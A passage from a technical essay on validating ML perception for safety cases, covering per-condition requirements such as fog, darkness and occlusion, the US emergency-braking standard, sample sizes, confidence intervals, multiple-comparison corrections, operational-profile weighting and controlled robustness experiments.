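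None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but failing did not always mean a large loss of accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised cars with 99.5% accuracy in the original images and 99.1% in noisy ones. Given the uncertainty in those estimates, to pass it would have needed to score about one percentage point higher on noisy images than on the originals, which is impossible when the original score is 99.5%. Another network had the worst result, and this was a real failure because its accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% on images with altered contrast. A rule that permits a small, stated loss of accuracy would distinguish between these two cases.

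Such a rule would need a second safeguard, because the requirement applies only to the average accuracy over the whole tolerated range. A model could meet it even if most of the permitted loss in accuracy fell on the most damaged images. Plotting accuracy against damage would reveal this.

The requirement is also relative to the model's own performance. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that meets the requirement because it classifies one image in three correctly both before and after a change in brightness. A safety case therefore also needs an absolute threshold for accuracy on clean images.

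The limits also don't carry over from one kind of image to another. On a collection of small, blurry images, people's accuracy dropped at a frost level of 0.61 instead of 0.84. A developer would have to repeat the experiment with images like those from the vehicle's own camera, and then work out how much real frost or fog corresponds to a given score. A human standard is also lenient in conditions where people see badly, such as darkness. Drivers' poor night vision is not a good reason to accept an emergency braking system that detects obstacles poorly at night.

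### What regulators require

The clearest legal example of thresholds by condition is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, a US rule on automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a new car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) when it is about to hit a vehicle, and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) when it detects a pedestrian.

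The car must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA listed performance in darkness among the key findings behind its 2023 proposal. The tests also cover a pedestrian crossing from behind an obstruction. An amendment in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in that scenario.

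The standard sets no recall figure. It tests the whole car, so the detector, the brakes and the software between them pass or fail together. It also has no overall score, so a good daytime result can't make up for a collision in the dark. But passing on a test track shows only that the car can stop for particular test dummies in particular scenarios, which is weak evidence of how often it would miss real pedestrians under the same lighting.

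NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models in preliminary tests had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, the conditions that the standard singles out. On 24 November 2026 the agency therefore proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the headline, this is still a proposal, open to public comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the change final.

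The proposal gives manufacturers more time but keeps the requirement for darkness. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, that called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". Manufacturers object to the standard itself. Their trade association has said that the standard will frustrate drivers and raise prices, and challenged it in court in January 2025. Harris and colleagues report that the case was still on hold in April 2026. NHTSA is also asking for data on unnecessary braking, which is sensible because a manufacturer could pass more of the night tests by making the detector more sensitive, and the car might then brake for shadows.

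Three other documents are less specific and set no minimum figure for any group or condition. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes how to derive safety requirements for an AI component but leaves the developer to choose the numbers. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance recommends reporting results for subgroups of patients. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to state its overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. Following these rules reveals a weak stratum, but someone still has to decide whether its performance is acceptable.

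### Whether good results can offset a weak stratum

The performance required in each condition often depends on whether good performance in common conditions can make up for poor performance in a rare one. Pai's target is an average over taxi operations, so it allows this in principle. The US braking standard does not, and neither do Shahbeigi and colleagues, whose requirement applies under all conditions in the ODD. They divide the ODD into parts, such as sun and rain, set requirements for each, and continue until the parts cover everything relevant. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, two cameras each find 85% of vehicles and together miss 2%. They add that the true figure will depend on weather, time of day and speed, and that the safety case should use a worst-case figure if possible.

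The argument for offsetting is based on total harm. In a city with 100 pedestrian collisions a year, half of them at night, an emergency brake that prevents 60% of daytime collisions and 20% of night-time ones would prevent 40 collisions a year. A rule that requires 50% both day and night would keep the brake off the road until its night performance improved, and each year until then, the 40 collisions it would have prevented would still happen.

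Requiring every stratum to pass also has a logical problem. An analyst can always divide strata further, by street, clothing or the angle of the light, until one contains only cases that the model got wrong. The requirement therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how fine the strata should be. The requirement can also waste effort on conditions that rarely occur. As Hu and colleagues point out, heavy snow may matter less for a car in the tropics.

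However, an average does not show who bears the risk. People who walk home from a late shift get the 20% protection every time, no matter how good the daytime performance is. The average also depends on the operational profile, which the developer has to estimate and which differs between owners. A threshold within each stratum applies whatever the mix of conditions.

Weak strata also tend to coincide with other weaknesses. The aircraft alert matters only when the pilots have overlooked the sign, which is more likely in fog. If the camera also does badly in fog, the alert is least reliable when the crew most needs it. Finally, some failures are repeatable. Shahbeigi and colleagues note that a particular input can make a model fail every time until someone fixes it. They hold that developers cannot deal with such failures using probabilities alone, and should go back through the safety process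 whenever validation finds a reproducible failure. Such a failure may be rare across a fleet but still happen daily to a driver whose route includes the input that causes it.

Whether good performance in one stratum can offset poor performance in another depends largely on what would happen without the system. An emergency brake supports a driver who is still responsible for braking. If it works badly at night, pedestrians are about as safe as they would be without it, unless drivers have come to rely on it. The case for offsetting is strong here. A driverless car replaces the driver, so poor performance in one stratum can leave the people in that stratum worse off than before, and protecting other people better by day doesn't compensate them. The developer could also exclude night from the ODD and keep the daytime benefit. The imaginary city example makes offsetting look better than it often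 is, because the only options in it are the whole system or nothing.

The US standard applies a strict rule to emergency brakes, but it doesn't keep weaker brakes off the road before the deadline. NHTSA says that almost all new light vehicles already come with automatic emergency braking, so the later deadline would postpone only the improvement. The agency estimates that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, figures that Harris and colleagues cite.

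A developer can also combine the two positions by setting a target for the average and a looser limit that no single condition may exceed. In Pai's example, the developer could keep the overall target of 2 missed signs in 10,000 and add a limit of 1 in 100 for each condition. By the binomial formula, that limit allows a miss rate per image of at most about 23%. A detector that misses 30% of foggy images would exceed the limit however rare fog was, but it would still meet the average target if fog affected only one taxi operation in 200. The figure of 1 in 100 is only an illustration. Choosing the real limit means deciding how much risk is acceptable for the people out in the fog, which can't be calculated from the binomial formula or the stopping distance.

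## Sample size, multiple comparisons and weighting

A limit such as a 1% miss rate applies to all the cases a detector will encounter under a given condition, but a test covers only a sample of them. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 20 at night has about a 60% chance of finding all ten pedestrians in a small night-time test, and the plot will then show 100% recall. A large test set makes such luck unlikely in the overall score, but stratifying divides the same cases into smaller groups, so luck again affects the score for each group.

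### Intervals for small strata

The simplest 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of the observed recall *p*, where *n* is the number of cases. If the detector finds ten pedestrians out of ten, this gives 100% to 100%, as if ten cases had removed all doubt. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. It contains every true recall that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, and its limits are

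(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten out of ten it gives 72% to 100%. The table compares the two intervals for a detector that finds 90% of the objects in a stratum.

| Cases in the stratum | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
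| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

In simulations, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that 95% Wald intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time in subgroups of 10, and 95.6% in subgroups of 200. Coverage can be much lower when recall is close to 100%. In the night-time example, the Wald interval excludes the true recall of 95% whenever the detector finds all ten pedestrians, which happens 60% of the time.

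For recall, *n* counts only the real objects or cases in the stratum. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. On 908 images that showed a lung lesion, its accuracy was 92% ± 2 percentage points and its recall was 44% ± 11 points. The margin for recall was wider because few of those patients had an enlarged heart.

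Neither interval accounts for errors in the condition labels, and both describe only one trained model. In *Beyond Point Estimates*, Lehmann and Paromau (2026) retrained an image classifier many times with different random seeds. Its accuracy averaged 87.2%, but they estimated that the worst tenth of runs fell below a threshold somewhere between 86.0% and 86.8%. A developer who retrains a model to fix a weak stratum therefore needs new intervals for every stratum.

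### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a requirement allows a miss rate of at most *p*. A detector that misses exactly that share gets through *n* independent cases without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence this probability must be no more than 5%, so the smallest possible test has

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

cases, all of them found. That is 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

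In Pai's example of the taxiing aircraft, verifying the limit of 10% per image takes only 29 independent images, but verifying the target of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations takes about 15,000 operations. Some limits are too low to verify in practice. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) considers a car that can tolerate one failure in a billion images, for which the formula requires three billion images without a failure.

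These are the smallest tests that can succeed, and a good detector will often fail them. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs 473 cases, and one that allows two needs 628. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends choosing the sample size to limit both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. By the usual approximation, the detector with the 0.5% miss rate needs a test of about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance of passing.

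Statistical methods can't reduce the minimum sample size without extra assumptions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser-based object detection, notes that the minimum holds for every test that is valid whatever the distribution of errors and in which fewer errors never weaken the evidence. Fitting a smooth curve, like the one for bridge cracks, requires fewer cases at each crack length because it also uses results from neighbouring lengths, but this works only if the curve has the right shape. The minimum doesn't apply to showing that a detector is too weak. Three misses in ten cases are enough to reject the claim that a detector's miss rate is at most 1%, since a detector with a 1% miss rate would miss three or more in only about one in 9,000 such tests.

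The cases also have to be independent, and successive video frames of the same pedestrian are not. The laser study therefore allows either a single frame or a whole recorded sequence to count as one independent case. If each case is a sequence, the tester needs 299 sequences.

A Bayesian assessor, who combines test results with prior beliefs, may demand even more evidence after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one set of cautious assumptions under which no amount of failure-free operation after a single failure restores the assessor's confidence.

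### Testing many strata at once

Three parameters with five bins each, such as distance, light and occlusion, make 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strata. At 299 cases per stratum, the developer needs about 37,400 cases. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of tests, which leaves 0.04% for each stratum. The minimum then rises to 779 cases per stratum, or about 97,400 in all.

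Whether the developer needs the correction depends on the claim. If the system may operate only when all 125 strata pass, 299 cases each are enough. A stratum that exceeds the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the chance that all 125 pass is also at most 5%. If the developer instead plans to keep whichever strata pass and exclude the rest from the ODD, the correction is needed, because with ten strata at or just above the 1% limit, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck.

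The first claim is very hard to establish with the minimum sample. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1% in every stratum, ten times better than required, would still miss about 37 of the 37,400 objects, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one stratum. To have a 90% chance of completing the test without a miss, it would need a true miss rate of about 3 in a million. Developers who want to prove a limit within each stratum therefore need larger samples that allow some misses, or fewer strata.

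Searching for weak strata brings the opposite error, a false alarm. If a model is equally good everywhere and an analyst tests 125 strata at the 5% level, about six will appear significantly different by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces these false alarms and is never less sensitive than plain Bonferroni. The analyst sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, where each *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance alone. The smallest must be at most 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next at most 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails. With four *p*-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.200, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first three are significant under Holm–Bonferroni.

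The meval toolbox of Sutariya and Petersen uses this correction and also limits the number of tests. Comparing every pair of 125 strata would take 7,750 tests, so the toolbox compares each stratum with a single opposite group. For women under 25, this is everyone who is neither female nor under 25. The user can also set a minimum stratum size and limit how many attributes to combine. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which strata to test after seeing the results, because the correction then misses some of the comparisons the analyst has in effect made. These tests detect differences between groups, so they would find none if a model were equally poor for everyone. A safety case needs a comparison with the acceptance threshold.

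Correcting for multiple comparisons can more than triple the evidence a safety claim needs. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built a program that silences heart alarms in intensive care when it considers them false. They wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine, and searched 885 combinations of two thresholds for one that met this limit. A single combination fixed in advance would need at least 59 silenced alarms, none of them genuine. With a Bonferroni correction for 885 combinations, the minimum rises to 191.

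When the combination was chosen on one part of the data and checked on another, only 1 of 15 training runs met the corrected limit. First using separate data to choose a smaller set of candidates raised this to 8. Holm–Bonferroni didn't help, because its first and strictest step is the same as Bonferroni's. Without a correction, when the threshold was the largest that met the 5% limit on the calibration data, the program exceeded the limit on new data in two thirds of runs. The same arithmetic applies to strata, so it is better to choose a few important ones before looking at the test results.

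### Scores that mislead when strata differ

Some scores change with the make-up of a stratum even if the model behaves the same way. For example, a model might find 90% of sick patients and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 90% in a group where half the patients are sick, but 32% in a group where 5% are. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 90% to 47%. Both figures are useful to a clinic that has to deal with the false alarms, but the drop doesn't mean that the model is worse at recognising disease in the second group.

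For such comparisons, meval offers a measure called precision gain:

precision gain = (precision − base rate) / ((1 − base rate) × precision),

where the base rate is the share of patients who are sick. It comes to 89% in both groups.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, as in meval's skin-lesion study, unless the model is equally good on sick and healthy patients. The groups in that study did not differ significantly in AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. AUROC does not depend on how many lesions are malignant. Accuracy can even rank groups in the opposite order from recall. In the data of Bissoto and colleagues, accuracy was 87% for white patients and 83% for Black patients, but the model found only 43% of the enlarged hearts among white patients and 60% among Black patients. It raised false alarms for 6% of white patients without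 the condition and 11% of Black patients without it.

Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often the events occur, tends to be larger in small groups. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten patients a 50% chance of disease, the share who turn out to be sick will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. With 1,000 patients, the average difference is about 1 point. Comparing the raw errors would make the model look worse calibrated for the smaller group, so meval includes a version that corrects for sample size.

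For the chest X-ray study, Sutariya and Petersen built a test set to address the problem of small groups. From 41,168 recordings, they drew up to 35 positive examples of each of 11 labels for each of the five largest racial groups, for a total of 1,757 recordings. Balancing the groups gives each one a usable interval, though with 35 cases the interval around a recall of 80% still runs from 64% to 90%. It also changes the overall score. The average AUROC was 0.84 on the validation data but 0.79 on this more diverse and difficult set, so neither figure can be assumed to hold in a hospital with a different mix of patients.

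### Why an overall guarantee does not cover each stratum

Syed and Yasaei's 5% limit applied to all silenced alarms together. They then looked separately at alarms from patients whose monitor had no usable pulse signal, which were about 6% of the alarms evaluated. Among the silenced alarms from these patients, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all the signals were present. The overall rate was 3.1%, well within the limit. Even if all 213 had been genuine, they would not have reached the 5% limit on their own.

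The evidence that this stratum exceeds 5% is weaker than it looks, because the counts combine three training runs that reuse the same alarms. Even in the worst run, the interval (3.8% to 18.1%) includes 5%. Alarms from the same patient are also not independent. The 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings, and the data do not identify patients. Proving a limit for this stratum alone would take far more data, so Syed and Yasaei point to a simpler alternative: never silencing an alarm when the pulse signal is missing. In a safety case, this narrows the ODD.

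Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, tried to prove an error limit for every stratum. The system in this study sorts requests to a digital assistant by intent, such as checking the calendar, and reuses a stored response when it is confident enough. Basu wanted to show, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of requests would get a wrong stored response. Over all requests in one benchmark, the system could meet this limit while answering 94% of them from storage. Of the eight individual intents, Basu could prove the limit only for the calendar, and only 61% of calendar requests could then use a stored response. The calendar intent had 167 examples for setting the confidence threshold, while the others had 32 to 78 each. Basu could not prove the limit for any of the 20 intents in a second benchmark.

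Basu recommends about 120 examples per intent, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded error but is loose when errors are rare. For yes-or-no errors, the zero-failure formula gives a minimum of 22 examples at the same limit and confidence, so some of the seven failed intents might have passed an exact test. The second benchmark would still have failed because its largest intent had only 16 examples.

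Conformal prediction has the same difficulty. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and adjusts the size of the set so that it contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This share is called coverage. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), standard sets calibrated on 2,000 samples had 90% coverage overall, but with a gap of 34 percentage points across subgroups. Calibrating every subgroup separately produced sets of three answers instead of about one, which is safe but tells the user little. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) found that separate calibration for four racial groups slightly increased the average gap between them, from 5.0 to 5.6 points. Separate calibration replaces one well-estimated limit with several noisy ones, so it helps only where each subgroup has enough data.

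### Weighting strata by the operational profile

With weights taken from the operational profile, the rule for aggregate performance turns stratum error rates into an estimate of the overall rate in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2022), apply this rule to very small strata, which they call cells. Their simplest example is an artificial problem in which each input is a point in a square, standing for a red or a green traffic light. The method has four steps:

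1. Divide the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same colour. The closest points of different colours were 0.004013 apart, so they used cells 0.004 wide, 62,500 in all.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use from how densely the collected data points lie around it.
3. Feed the model random points from each cell and count the wrong answers.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share and add up the results.

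The average error rate was 0.30% with equal weights and 0.49% with the estimated profile. The second figure was higher because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the colours, where inputs were also most common.

The ordinary test error was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. If the test points also follow the profile, both figures estimate the same quantity, so a safety case would have to explain the difference. Empty cells are a possible cause. They contain no data points to show which colour is right, so the method treats the model's most common answer in each cell as correct. If the model is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts the cell as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that treating the most common answer as correct is a strong assumption when the model has such regions, and suggest asking people to label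 more data.

The stated upper limit of 0.490% is also surprisingly close to the estimate. It follows from the published figures only if the number listed as the variance is really the standard deviation. If that number is the variance, the limit is about 0.88%.

Images have too many pixels for a grid like this, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a neural network, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test a random selection of cells. These cells don't correspond to conditions such as fog or distance, so an engineer can't easily tell from a cell with poor results what to exclude from the ODD.

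All such estimates depend on the profile. For the detector that misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 40% at night, if the developer underestimates the share of night-time pedestrians by one percentage point, the estimated miss rate will be 0.39 points too low. If that share could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the overall miss rate could be about 3% to 7%, and a cautious developer would use the higher figure in the safety case. An error in the profile doesn't change the estimate when all strata have the same miss rate, so the stratified plot also shows how much the profile matters.

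When the test data don't match the profile, Dong and colleagues suggest weighting the data points, generating new ones, or drawing on expert knowledge and records from similar products. Collecting data on the profile takes fairly little effort because nobody has to label the right answers. But weighting can't make up for a shortage of cases. Suppose half of all pedestrians appear at night, but only 20 of the 1,000 in the test set do. The weighted miss rate of 20.5% then has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points if the test set had 500 pedestrians at night and 500 by day. A stratum with no test cases could have any miss rate up to 100%, so the upper limit on the overall miss rate has to count that stratum's whole share of use as misses.

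### The older debate about dividing up the inputs

Software engineers had a similar argument long before neural networks. In partition testing, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries one or more inputs from each. In random testing, the tester draws inputs according to the operational profile and ignores the classes. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) concluded in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that partition testing adds little confidence in a program that passes, even though it seems the more thorough method.

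Hamlet and Taylor compared the chance that random testing and partition testing would each find at least one failure. For *n* random tests of a program that fails at rate *θ*, this is 1 − (1 − *θ*)^*n*. For partition testing, it is 1 minus the product of the (1 − *θ*)^*n* terms for each class, using that class's failure rate and number of tests. In one simulation with 25 classes, one test per class found a failure 68% of the time, and 25 random tests did so 58% of the time. Purer classes, in which nearly all inputs fail or nearly all succeed, made little difference. Partition testing had a larger advantage, 71% against 48%, when users rarely reached the classes with high failure rates. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing the inputs helps when testers already suspect where the failures are.

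Finding failures and gaining confidence are different aims. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million successful random tests. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 25, no matter how well the tester chose the classes. They called dividing inputs into classes this way "divide and founder", because confidence in the whole program requires even more confidence in each part. They also distrusted final tests that reuse old debugging tests, since programmers have already fixed the faults those tests exposed.

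Their argument concerns the failure rate of the whole program, while a stratified plot is meant to show the rate in each stratum. If the 37,400 cases in the earlier example followed the operational profile and the detector found every object, they would show with 95% confidence that the overall miss rate was below 0.008%. If the same cases were spread evenly over 125 strata, they would show only that each stratum's rate was below 1%. The second result may still be more useful for an emergency brake that has to work in the dark, because an overall rate of 0.008% is compatible with the detector missing everyone in a condition that occurs once in 20,000 cases.

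## Experiments that vary one condition at a time

To learn how fog affects a detector, an engineer can run a controlled experiment by taking one scene, adding fog and changing nothing else. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the clear version and misses the same pedestrian in the foggy one, the fog caused the miss. If the engineer instead compared separate sets of foggy and clear photographs, the sets would probably also differ in location, traffic and time of day, so the engineer couldn't tell how much of the difference in results was due to fog.

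Reusing the same scenes also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear images and 870 of 1,000 in foggy ones. If these are separate sets of pedestrians, the drop of 3 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. If they are the same pedestrians, and fog makes the detector miss 40 that it found in clear images and find 10 that it missed, the margin is about 1.4 points.

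### Haze on traffic signs

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied this design to neural networks that read speed-limit signs. Their tool, also called DeepCert, changes every pixel of an image by the formula

*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*,

where *x* is the pixel's original colour, *C* is the colour of the haze and *ε* is the haze level. At *ε* = 0 the image is unchanged, and at *ε* = 1 it is a single flat colour.

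For each clean image that the model reads correctly, DeepCert looks for the haze level at which the model starts to get the sign wrong. It tries 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the model is still right or 0.25 if it is wrong. Each test halves the interval that contains the failure level, so after nine tests the interval is narrower than 0.002. The accuracy at any haze level is the share of images with a higher failure level.

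Paterson and colleagues trained six models, two at each of three levels of complexity, and tested them on 4,110 images of seven speed limits. On clean images, model 3A was the most accurate at 98.8%, followed by 3B at 98.4%, but 3B was better beyond a haze level of about 0.7. Among the four simpler models, 2A was best on clean images, but others overtook it with even a little haze. The ranking also depended on which condition was varied. Model 2B performed fairly well under haze but badly under changes in contrast.

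3A's lead on clean images is about 16 images out of 4,110, so a developer who expects thick haze would lose little by choosing 3B. Paterson and colleagues also suggest switching between models as the haze thickens, which would require a reliable haze sensor.

A flat curve can be misleading. For one of the seven speed limits, haze hardly affected accuracy, even at the highest levels, because both 3A and 3B assigned a completely blank image to that speed limit. A plot of recall for this class alone would make the models look robust to haze, even though they were giving the same answer whether or not a sign was visible.

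### Testing some levels and proving all of them

Formal verification can cover a whole range of haze levels, including those between the tested points. Paterson and colleagues used a program called Marabou, which treats the haze level for a given image as an unknown and searches for any value from 0 to a chosen limit at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If Marabou proves that no such value exists, the model classifies that image correctly throughout the range.

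The two methods agreed on all 30 traffic signs that Paterson and colleagues checked with their two simplest models. They disagreed on one picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The model's answer changed with the haze as follows.

| Haze level | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Truck |
| 0.0723 | Car |
| 0.15 | Car |
| 0.18 | Truck |
| 0.2 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

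Marabou found the failure at a haze level of 0.0723, while the search by testing found only the one at 0.365. The search had moved from 0.5 to 0.25, where the model was right, so it never tried a lower level. The search relies on the assumption that a model that fails at one haze level also fails at every higher level, which was false for this model. Testing at regular steps of 0.05 would have found the first failure with 20 tests instead of nine, but it could still miss a failure that spans a narrower range of haze levels.

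Marabou can verify only certain kinds of network, and Paterson and colleagues used it only on their simplest models, with 30 images for each. The proofs are also about the haze formula, so they apply to real haze only as far as the formula matches it.

Most earlier verification work instead examined how far every pixel could change before the model failed. For one traffic sign, the two simplest models tolerated the same pixel change, 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one could read the sign up to a haze level of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. This supports the warning in AMLAS that proving a model tolerates tiny pixel changes is little evidence of how it handles weather.

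### Hiding part of a pedestrian

Occlusion, where one object hides another, is harder to vary than haze because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. A pedestrian who is 60% hidden counts as heavily occluded in the CityPersons dataset but moderately occluded in EuroCity Persons. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) estimated how much of the body's surface was hidden, using a rule that doctors devised to estimate the extent of burns. They collected 724 images of 820 people, who ranged from fully visible to 99% hidden, and tested seven detectors at ten levels of occlusion.

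All seven detectors got worse as occlusion increased. Most began to miss many more people once over half the body was hidden, but RetinaNet did so from about 30%. CenterNet had the highest mean average precision for people up to 80% hidden, and MaskRCNN had the highest beyond that. Each occlusion level included at least 55 people. With 55 people, the 95% interval around a recall of 80% runs from 68% to 88%, so small differences between detectors at a single level are not reliable.

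Two of the detectors, SSD and SSDlite, found the most people at high levels of occlusion, but they also produced about 100 times as many false alarms as FasterRCNN and R-FCN. In one image, SSD produced 84 detections of people, and only one was correct. These two detectors would rank highest for heavily occluded pedestrians if recall were the only measure, but a car could not use their output without further filtering.

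The experiment is only partly controlled. Gilroy and colleagues pasted obstacles over some photographs of fully visible people, but used other images in which an obstacle already hid part of the person. Pose, background and type of obstacle can therefore differ between occlusion levels. To check one possible confounder, they split the images by whether the person's head was visible. The performance of the three detectors tested this way declined with occlusion in both groups.

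They also ran all seven detectors on KITTI, a collection of street recordings with three broad occlusion labels. MaskRCNN, not CenterNet, came first overall on KITTI. People in KITTI also vary in distance and lighting, so the results can't show how much of a detector's decline is due to occlusion.

### Fog measured in metres

DeepCert's haze level has no unit, which makes it hard to compare with a weather record. In the usual model of fog, an object at distance *d* keeps e^(−*βd*) of its contrast, where *β* is the density of the fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, or about 3/*β*. If visibility is 100 metres, the haze level, taken as the share of contrast lost, is 0.26 for a sign 10 metres away, 0.70 at 40 metres and 0.91 at 80 metres. In that fog, model 3B would overtake 3A at about 40 metres.

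A single haze level is reasonable for a close-up of a sign because the whole sign is at nearly the same distance. In a street scene, distant objects should fade more than near ones. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) describes adding this kind of fog to KITTI photographs and laser scans, using the distance to each object, and grading it by visibility. The study uses artificial fog because recordings of real fog usually lack visibility labels. The lack of labels also makes it difficult to check artificial fog against real fog.

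The fog formula has other settings that could affect the curve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) sets out tests of a drone detector at ten fog levels. The test images have no measured distances, so the fog follows an assumed pattern of depth across the picture. As a control, the researchers repeat the test at the same ten densities with the fog spread evenly. If the two curves differ, the assumed pattern accounts for part of the result. The researchers also vary the fog's brightness at three of the ten levels. A developer who uses synthetic fog in a safety case should include checks like these, since a reviewer can't otherwise tell which features of the curve come from the formula.

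Tests with controlled fog can also help in choosing training data. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports that models trained for light and moderate fog sometimes matched or beat models trained only on very heavy fog. Its heaviest fog has a density of 0.12, which limits visibility to about 25 metres. In that fog, a pedestrian 22 metres away (the stopping distance at 30 km/h on a slippery road) keeps only 7% of the original contrast, so such images may give a model little to learn from.

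### A simulated approach to a stop sign

A simulator can vary the whole scene, including the position of the sun and of parked vehicles. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to run five detectors on the view from a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). To pass, the detectors' average confidence that a stop sign was present had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road, and then stay at 0.75 or higher.

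The researchers varied cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun over three levels each, and occlusion over four. Changing one condition at a time from the baseline would have taken 14 runs. They ran all 972 combinations, and then another 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstacle. Testing combinations is the main advance on DeepCert, which tested haze, blur and contrast only separately.

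Fog and a low sun had the greatest effect among the weather conditions. Occlusion also mattered in the individual runs. When an ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and didn't reach 0.75 until the car was about 13.5 metres away. With darkness, cloud, rain and fog added, confidence reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres. Vassilev and colleagues present the second run as an example of conditions compounding each other, but the ambulance alone caused most of the delay.

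In another run, with the ambulance, darkness and heavy rain, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and dropped to 0.55 three metres later. This drop could make a car stop braking too early, but a table with one score for each condition would not show it.

The pass mark is too lenient for rain. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance in every scenario, although they calculated that a wet road roughly doubles it. A detector that recognises the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would pass, but the car might not stop in time.

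Their heat maps can also mislead, because they show the spread of the confidence scores instead of the share of signs found. If every detector misses the sign, the spread is zero. For a sign whose colour and texture the researchers had altered, average confidence fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres, and the spread narrowed because the detectors agreed on the wrong answer.

### Track tests by light and clothing

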